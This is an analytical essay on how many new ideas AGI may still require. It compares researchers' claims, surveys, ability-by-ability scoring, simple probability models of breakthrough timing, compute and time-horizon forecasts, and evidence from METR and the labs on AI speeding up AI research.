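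Brockman's claim is reasonable if AGI means unusually broad competence. In OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra laid out a circuit board, drafted a tax return, formatted a contract and built a 3D game, and few people could do all four. The claim is much harder to defend under the definition in OpenAI's charter, since models still fail most of the realistic legal tasks that Todd cites, and much valuable work is physical.

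The statements from 2026 differ in their standards as much as in their counts.

| Speaker | New ideas still needed | What the system must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January | Probably one or two | Everything the human mind can do, at its most creative, plus physical skill |
| Hassabis, April | Even odds of none; otherwise one or two | Not restated in full, but he still wanted a system that could invent a game as good as Go |
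| LeCun, January | A different approach | Match human intelligence, including in the physical world |
| Amodei, February | Perhaps none | Match Nobel Prize winners and do any digital work |
| Sutton, August | No count; language models are about a quarter of intelligence | Achieve goals by learning from experience |
| Brockman, September | None, since AGI has arrived | Left to the reader |

### What surveys have asked

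Famous researchers may not be typical, so surveys are a useful check. The best known comes from a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The survey's 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, rated the chance that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". According to Nature, 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough.

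The result shows that Amodei's view was unpopular among academic researchers, but it is weak evidence of how many breakthroughs remain. A respondent who thought one modest improvement was missing and another who thought the whole field was taking the wrong approach could both have chosen "very unlikely". The phrase "current AI approaches" is also unclear, and some respondents may have thought only of larger pretraining runs while others included RL. The survey predates most of the progress with reasoning models. People at the leading companies, who see unpublished results but also have a stake in them, made up a small part of the sample.

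An earlier survey suggests that the most vocal researchers can give a false impression of what their field thinks. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked language technology researchers whether scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field, given the resources that might exist this century. Only 17% agreed, but respondents guessed, on average, that 47% of their colleagues would.

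The 2022 question asked about practical language problems, an easier goal than AGI, so the two results don't show a trend. Since then, bigger models with further training have largely solved many of the problems specialists were working on in 2022, such as translation and summarisation. That counts against treating the 76% as a reliable forecast, although the sceptics may be right about AGI.

### Scoring AGI ability by ability

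In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to replace such opinions with measurement. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to correlate in people, and made each worth ten points out of 100.

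| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (holding and using information during a task) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage (keeping newly learned information) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling facts without inventing them) | 4 | 4 |
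| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The separate scores are more informative than the total. From the first model to the second, the reasoning score rose from zero to seven and the mathematics score reached full marks, but the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long context windows partly hide this weakness, because a model can reread a record of past events without having learned from them. They also warn that a system that scored 90 in total but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia.

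A total of 57 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, because the equal weights are a convention and some points are harder to earn than others. Memory storage accounts for only ten of GPT-5's 43 missing points, yet it may need more research than the other 33 combined. An assistant that had to relearn a firm's accounting rules every morning would be frustrating to use, even with full marks on everything else.

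The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already scored ten out of ten for mathematics, so a model that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher. This is reasonable for a definition of AGI, but it means the total score can stay the same while AI becomes much more capable. The ten abilities don't include physical skills, so a system could score 100 and still not meet Hassabis's definition.

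A deeper difficulty is that the theory describes people, whose abilities tend to go together. Someone who does well on these ten kinds of test will probably cope with many untested tasks too. Language models have much more uneven abilities, so a model could do well on all ten and still be poor at choosing a research question, a skill that has no category of its own.

Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, and Laura Hiscott used the scores in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, also from October 2025, to separate gaps that ordinary engineering should close from gaps that need a breakthrough. They expected ordinary engineering to close most of them, since models were already improving steadily at abilities such as vision and reasoning. The main exception was long-term memory storage, which they equated with continual learning.

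This method is better than giving a single number because a reader can disagree with one judgement without rejecting the rest. But the result depends on what counts as memory. If an agent may keep a memory file and search it, then existing agents already store some new information and would deserve more than zero without any new idea. If the knowledge has to change the model's weights, the score of zero is fair, and closing the gap probably requires a breakthrough. Amodei and Patel have much the same disagreement over whether notes and long prompts can replace learning on the job.

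### Would reasoning models have counted?

Reasoning models are the best recent test of estimates of how many breakthroughs remain, because they added an ability that many people had listed as missing. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, and Hassabis still named reasoning as a missing piece in January 2025. In 2023, someone could sensibly have listed reasoning as a breakthrough that AGI required.

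In hindsight, o1 looked less like a breakthrough because it combined two existing ideas. In April 2026, Hassabis described the thinking modes of current models as aspects of what AlphaGo had pioneered "coming back now". By that account, the field used old ideas to close one of its largest gaps.

Breakthroughs often look smaller in hindsight, even the transformer, which Hassabis uses as his unit for counting them. The 2017 paper that introduced it built on attention, a mechanism researchers had introduced for translation three years earlier. Its new idea was to rely on attention alone and drop the step-by-step processing of earlier designs, which a historian could call either a breakthrough or a very good simplification.

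The same ambiguity affects the items on today's lists. Hassabis treats more efficient context as a possible subject for a breakthrough, while Amodei calls longer context an engineering problem. If a team solved it, they could still disagree about whether the number of remaining breakthroughs had gone down. Hassabis also told Kantrowitz that he counts innovation as part of "scaling up". If so, "no breakthroughs needed" can be compatible with years of inventive research, and his position is closer to Amodei's than it appears from their numbers.

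### Gaps that nobody can see yet

A count of remaining breakthroughs can only include gaps that people know about, and one weakness can hide another. The agents of 2023 usually lost track of a long task within a few steps, so nobody could find out how they would handle a week of independent research. Kirgis and colleagues could observe how readily their agents gave up on ambitious ideas only after models had become reliable enough to work for days. Better judgement may need a new idea, or it may come with more training.

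The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* argues that Hassabis seems unsure he knows the full list of what is still needed, and so should be less confident about how soon the work will be finished. This is a fair objection to any exact count. His 2025 and 2026 lists differ, which supports the objection, although a person answering without preparation will not name the same things every time.

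Lists of missing breakthroughs can also be too long. Before 2020, researchers treated translation, summarisation and question answering as separate problems, with different data and often different methods. Large pretrained models then learned to do all three, so anyone who had counted one breakthrough per problem would have overestimated how many were needed. A single advance could likewise close several of today's gaps, particularly those in memory.

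These two errors push in opposite directions, and there is no good way to estimate their sizes. Hidden gaps seem more serious for strict definitions like Hassabis's, because no AI system has come close enough to inventing a major theory for anyone to study what stops it. For narrower definitions based on digital work, someone would more likely have noticed a large unknown obstacle, because companies already use many agents.

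### What the speakers have to gain

Nearly everyone who has given a prominent estimate has a company or research programme that would benefit if the estimate were right. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models built with present methods, so customers and investors have more reason to pay if those methods are sufficient. LeCun's company builds world models, and Sutton's company works on continual learning. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain". But he also described Google DeepMind's deep bench of researchers as an advantage because the company can pursue both scaling and new ideas, and that advantage is greater if new ideas are needed.

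OpenAI once had a legal reason to be careful with the term "AGI", because its earlier agreement with Microsoft attached contractual consequences to reaching it. Brockman said at the Astra briefing that the term was no longer tied to such a trigger, so he could use it without setting off a dispute between the companies. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term with no downside for OpenAI. That is too cynical about what Brockman believes, but it helps explain why he could use the term so freely.

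Incentives are a poor reason to dismiss the technical arguments, because several of these people held their views before they had a company to promote. LeCun published his case for world models in 2022, three years before he left Meta, and he says his opinion of language models made him unpopular there. Amodei wrote down his hypothesis in 2017, four years before Anthropic existed. They seem to have chosen their companies to fit their beliefs. They can be sincere and still be wrong, and a founder who has raised a billion dollars for an idea will find it harder to give up.

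Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Amodei said in February that AGI had clearly not arrived, although Anthropic would have gained from suggesting otherwise. Hassabis's move to even odds in April is a weaker example, because it made the research strength he had advertised in January less valuable.

Experts' lists of what is missing are more useful than their counts of remaining breakthroughs, because the lists overlap even where the counts differ. Hassabis, Sutton, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Khoja and Hiscott all list continual learning or long-term memory. Amodei thinks AGI may not require it, but says Anthropic is working on it. Some of this agreement may be fashion, since these people read and answer one another. But they disagree about nearly everything else, including whether language models are the right place to start, so a gap that almost all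 of them name is probably real.

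## How many years do forecasts give, and how do missing ideas enter them?

Two people can agree that AGI requires two more breakthroughs and still give dates ten years apart. To turn that count into a date, they also have to guess how often breakthroughs arrive, whether researchers must find them in a fixed order, and how long it takes to build a working system from a new idea.

### From a count to a date

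Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random and the average wait for any particular one is m years. The chance that it arrives within t years is

1 − e^(−t/m)

With an average wait of four years, the chance within five years is 71%. (Four years is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the rate.)

If AGI requires two breakthroughs and the second builds on the first, researchers cannot start on the second until they have the first. The chance of having both within t years is then

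1 − e^(−t/m) × (1 + t/m)

This gives 36% for five years. If separate teams can look for both at once, and neither search affects the other, the two chances multiply:

(1 − e^(−t/m))²

The result is 51%, so it matters a good deal whether the ideas depend on each other. A company can work on world models without having solved continual learning, but several other parts of Sutton's OaK design can't work until continual learning is reliable.

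| Breakthroughs needed, with an average wait of four years each | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 53% | 71% | 92% | 2.8 years |
| Two, in parallel | 28% | 51% | 84% | 4.9 years |
| Two, in sequence | 17% | 36% | 71% | 6.7 years |

If research doubles in speed, the average wait for each breakthrough falls to two years, and the chance of two breakthroughs in sequence within five years rises from 36% to 71%.

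Several of these assumptions could fail. For example, the formulas cover only the time until the last idea is found, but turning an idea into a product can take years. Five years passed between the transformer paper and ChatGPT. If a company needs two years to build AGI once it has the last idea, a five-year forecast leaves three years to find the ideas and should use the three-year column.

The formulas also imply that after three years without a breakthrough, the expected wait is still four more years. That is reasonable only if the forecaster knows the true rate. Someone who initially thought an average wait of two years and one of eight years equally likely should, after those three years, assign about 75% probability to the eight-year average. The searches are also unlikely to be independent, since one idea might fill two gaps, or a shortage of chips might delay both searches.

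The number of missing ideas is also uncertain. If we again take Hassabis's January remark to mean a 70% chance that AGI requires one or two new ideas, and assume that two ideas would have to be found in sequence, the average over the possibilities is a 67% chance of having every necessary idea within five years. Using his even odds from April instead raises this to 77%. Switching the assumption from sequence to parallel changes the result by more than that.

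### How Hassabis's date moved

In December 2025 Hassabis told Axios that AGI could still be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was talking about 2030, possibly sooner, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal's magazine that it was two to three years away, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reports that in June he said three to five years, give or take a year, at Stanford's business school. The middle of his range moved more than four years earlier in ten months, from mid-2033 to spring 2029.

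He does not seem to have lowered his standard for AGI to reach this forecast. He still defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that he also proposes an "Einstein Test". He has described it as training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

His reasons are less clear. 24matins attributes the change to progress in autonomous agents, while 澎湃新闻 points to his drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. Neither account mentions a solution to continual learning, which Hassabis still listed as missing in April. He has also acknowledged using a more urgent tone to get governments, economists and the public to take AGI more seriously, so some of the change may be in how he talks.

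If AGI still needed two breakthroughs, one after the other, and each took four years on average, the chance of getting both within three years would be only 17%. Even if research went twice as fast, the chance would be 44%. Hassabis's forecast makes more sense if he now thinks that AGI probably requires no new idea, or that AI will help find one quickly.

### Other forecasters, surveys and markets

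Other prominent forecasts vary more, and several are more than a year old. Ilya Sutskever gave his in the November 2025 interview with Patel, and Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate, at a conference in August 2025.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | October 2024 | Years, if not a decade | Human-level AI built around a world model |
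| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does |
| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2025 | 5 to 20 years | AGI, without a detailed definition |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years | A system that learns as well as a person |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | Probably 1 to 3 years; 90% within ten | A "country of geniuses in a data center" |
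| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | Every cognitive ability that people have |

The width of a forecast partly reflects whether the forecaster expects to wait for new ideas, because discoveries that arrive at random produce wide ranges. If one idea is missing and the average wait is four years, there is an 80% chance that it arrives between five months and nine years from now. Sutskever, who thinks models lack a basic ability to generalise, gives a suitably wide range. A window of two to three years suits someone who expects mostly engineering, which companies can schedule more easily than discoveries.

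Surveys give later dates, but the dates depend heavily on the question. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, that date had been 2060. But when respondents were asked about machines taking over every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

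The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel that surveys experts regularly. In results from November 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance that progress by 2030 would be "rapid", with AI outperforming any human software engineer and reducing years of research to weeks or days. The average expert gave a 28% chance to a scenario in which AI remained a useful assistant. The questions describe outcomes without naming AGI, which avoids some arguments about definitions, but they do not cover whether those outcomes require new ideas.

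In 2020, the typical forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus put general AI about 50 years away. By December 2024, forecasters gave even odds of it arriving by 2031. Metaculus requires a system to pass a long Turing test, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date even if a system met the other requirements. Prediction markets often use a simpler test. Kalshi, for example, has offered a contract on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. The price of such a contract depends on what a company will say, which can be only loosely connected to capability, as Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" shows.

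### How formal models treat new ideas

Compute-based models estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI and when companies will have that much. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for the foundation Open Philanthropy based the training requirement on estimates of how much computation the human brain does. It gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved the date to about 2040.

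Such a model handles new ideas through a rate of algorithmic progress. If AGI would require R operations with today's methods and the largest run uses C, the wait is

t = ln(R/C) / (g_c + g_a)

where g_c is the yearly growth of computation and g_a that of algorithmic progress, both as natural logarithms. Suppose R is 1,000 times C and computation triples every year. If methods improve sixfold a year, the wait is 2.4 years. With Epoch AI's older estimate of 2.8-fold, it is 3.2 years. If R is really a million times C, the waits double.

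The model accounts for breakthroughs because the historical rate already includes big ideas such as the transformer. It spreads them evenly over time and assumes that more computation could replace any of them. If AGI required an idea that no amount of computation could replace, the model's date would be too early, because companies would have enough chips by then but still lack the method. An unusually good idea could instead reduce R suddenly, and the date would then be too late.

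A forecaster can correct for this by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of enough computation within five years. If AGI also requires a separate breakthrough with an average wait of four years, the chance of having both in that time is 57%. If it requires two such breakthroughs, one after the other, the chance is 28%. A forecaster who thinks AGI is equally likely to require one such breakthrough or none would get 69%. Multiplying assumes that the supply of chips and the search for ideas are independent, which is doubtful because researchers use the same chips for their experiments.

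Another approach extrapolates from what models can do. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculates that this had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of companies' computation, but its median estimate is still three years to AGI.

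The forecast date depends heavily on which growth trend is used. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long. If the horizon grew tenfold each year, it would reach that length in 2.1 years, by mid-2028. Threefold yearly growth would take 4.4 years, until autumn 2030.

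The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published the AI Futures model at the end of 2025. It combines this kind of trend with a model of the research process. It first extrapolates time horizons to estimate when AI could do all of a company's programming, then estimates how much faster research would go with automated programmers and with AI that gets better at choosing experiments. Faster research improves the AI, which speeds up research again. The model put full automation of coding about three years later than the group's earlier forecast, mainly because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

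Unlike a model with a fixed rate of algorithmic progress, this model can represent AI finding new ideas. But it would miss a barrier that appears only in work lasting months, because the trend is based on much shorter tasks, which usually have a clear test of success. It also assumes that AI's judgement about research improves smoothly as models get better. If good judgement required a breakthrough, the feedback would be much weaker than the model predicts.

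### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

AI's effect on research matters for every forecast, because AI could speed up both the search for missing ideas and the engineering. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

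OpenAI's November figures show coding agents improving quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users.

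These estimates come from the company that sells the agents, and researchers probably give agents the tasks they expect them to complete. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's September success charts left out uncertain outcomes. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had more computing power, so it is hard to tell how many of the extra experiments were due to agents.

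METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside investigation. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

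If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2, so AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.7. In the earlier calculation, a factor of 1.7 gives about a 62% chance of two breakthroughs in sequence within five years. But this assumes that faster gains on benchmarks mean faster discovery of ideas, which METR did not measure.

The "twice as fast" estimate is also uncertain. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found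 most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. However, Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not looking for a dramatic result.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger speedup for researchers. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Her argument has three steps:

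1. Progress comes from more training computation and from better methods, which Anthropic sometimes calls "compute multipliers". If computation grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra puts the factor at roughly two to three.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment computation does not speed up, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
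3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough figure is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is close. But the squaring also magnifies any error in the starting figure. Suppose computation normally triples each year while methods improve sixfold. Doubling the overall rate of progress would then require 6.8 times the labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If the true acceleration is 1.4, as METR estimated using all developers' models, 2.7 times the labour would be enough.

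A separate calculation by Kwa (2026), also at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output did not necessarily grow eightfold. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa's economic models imply that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

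Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the lab had found no significant speedup, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. The lab credited its strongest recent model to more computation and organisational investment. Techkoll's *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste språng* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads the lab, told the Financial Times in late November that AI self-improvement was behind the latest leap in its models' abilities.

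The newest models may have changed the situation within a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may count AI-written code and training data as self-improvement even when overall progress stays on trend. The October finding is better evidence for the period it covers, because it is based on a measured trend, while his statement came without published figures.

### Faster engineering or new concepts?

Better engineering helps researchers find ideas, because they can test more of them. But the benefit is limited if thinking of the idea takes most of the time. Suppose the four-year wait consists of two years to think of the right idea and two years to build and test it. If AI makes the building and testing ten times as fast, the wait falls only to 2.2 years, and the chance of two breakthroughs in sequence within five years rises from 36% to about 66%. If AI also made the thinking ten times as fast, the wait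 would be under five months and the two breakthroughs would be almost certain.

Most of the measured speedup so far is in engineering. OpenAI writes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The public cannot check this finding, because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks.

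Three AI researchers discussed what might still get in the way in September 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked them to suppose that superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036 and to name the most likely technical reason. (Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more.)

Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, said models might become excellent at everything developers can put into a benchmark or training environment without generalising to the real world, especially if continual learning also proved extremely hard. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, expected a series of bottlenecks. He said each new model impresses people until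 they notice its poor judgement or its failure to check itself, and he could not predict how many times this would happen. He also said a researcher does not become 100 times as productive by using a model that writes far more code than a person.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, asked how far the present recipe, transformers with reinforcement learning, is from the best learner that could run on a chip. He raised the possibility that a company could have hundreds of thousands of automated researchers all refining this recipe. If a much better kind of learner exists but small changes to today's models do not lead to it, the researchers might produce years of steady improvement without finding it.

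The evidence is mixed on whether AI can find new concepts. An internal Claude model found, without human input, the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most experts would surely have counted as a new idea. But a proof can be checked, and when Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge open-ended research themselves, they abandoned their most promising ideas. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead research there by mid-2027, and that this research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. This assumes that the harder parts of research will be automated as quickly as the easier ones.

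Continual learning may be one of the easier missing ideas for AI to find, because researchers already have tests for it. A program can train a small network on thousands of tasks in a row and measure how well it still learns and how much it has forgotten. Agents could try a huge number of methods this way with modest computing power. But a method that works in a small network may still fail in a large one, and testing it there requires the chips that companies are shortest of. Hassabis's standard also includes inventing an important theory, and nobody has an automatic test for whether a new question is worth asking.
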